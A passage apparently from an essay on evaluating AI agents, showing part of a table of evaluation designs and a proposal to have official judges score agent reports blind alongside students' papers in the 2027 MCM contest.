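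| Blind expert preference | The choice of weights; bias in an LLM judge | Professional work on every task, plus expert graders | High for well-specified tasks | Medium, because experts can miss hidden errors | Experts prefer the agent's work on these tasks |
| Later outcomes | Credit for persuasive writing | Cheap to score, but slow | High for forecasts, low for most designs and policies | High | The agent's model predicts better |

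Researchers can combine several of these designs. They could give agents the 2027 MCM problems when the contest opens and stop the agents at the students' deadline, before any winning papers are public. With COMAP's permission, official judges could read the agents' reports among the students' papers without knowing which were which. The reports would have to follow the 25-page limit, and researchers would have to submit every report an agent produced, or a random sample, rather than the best ones. If one of the problems asked for a forecast, researchers could later check whether the papers the judges rated highest had made the most accurate predictions.
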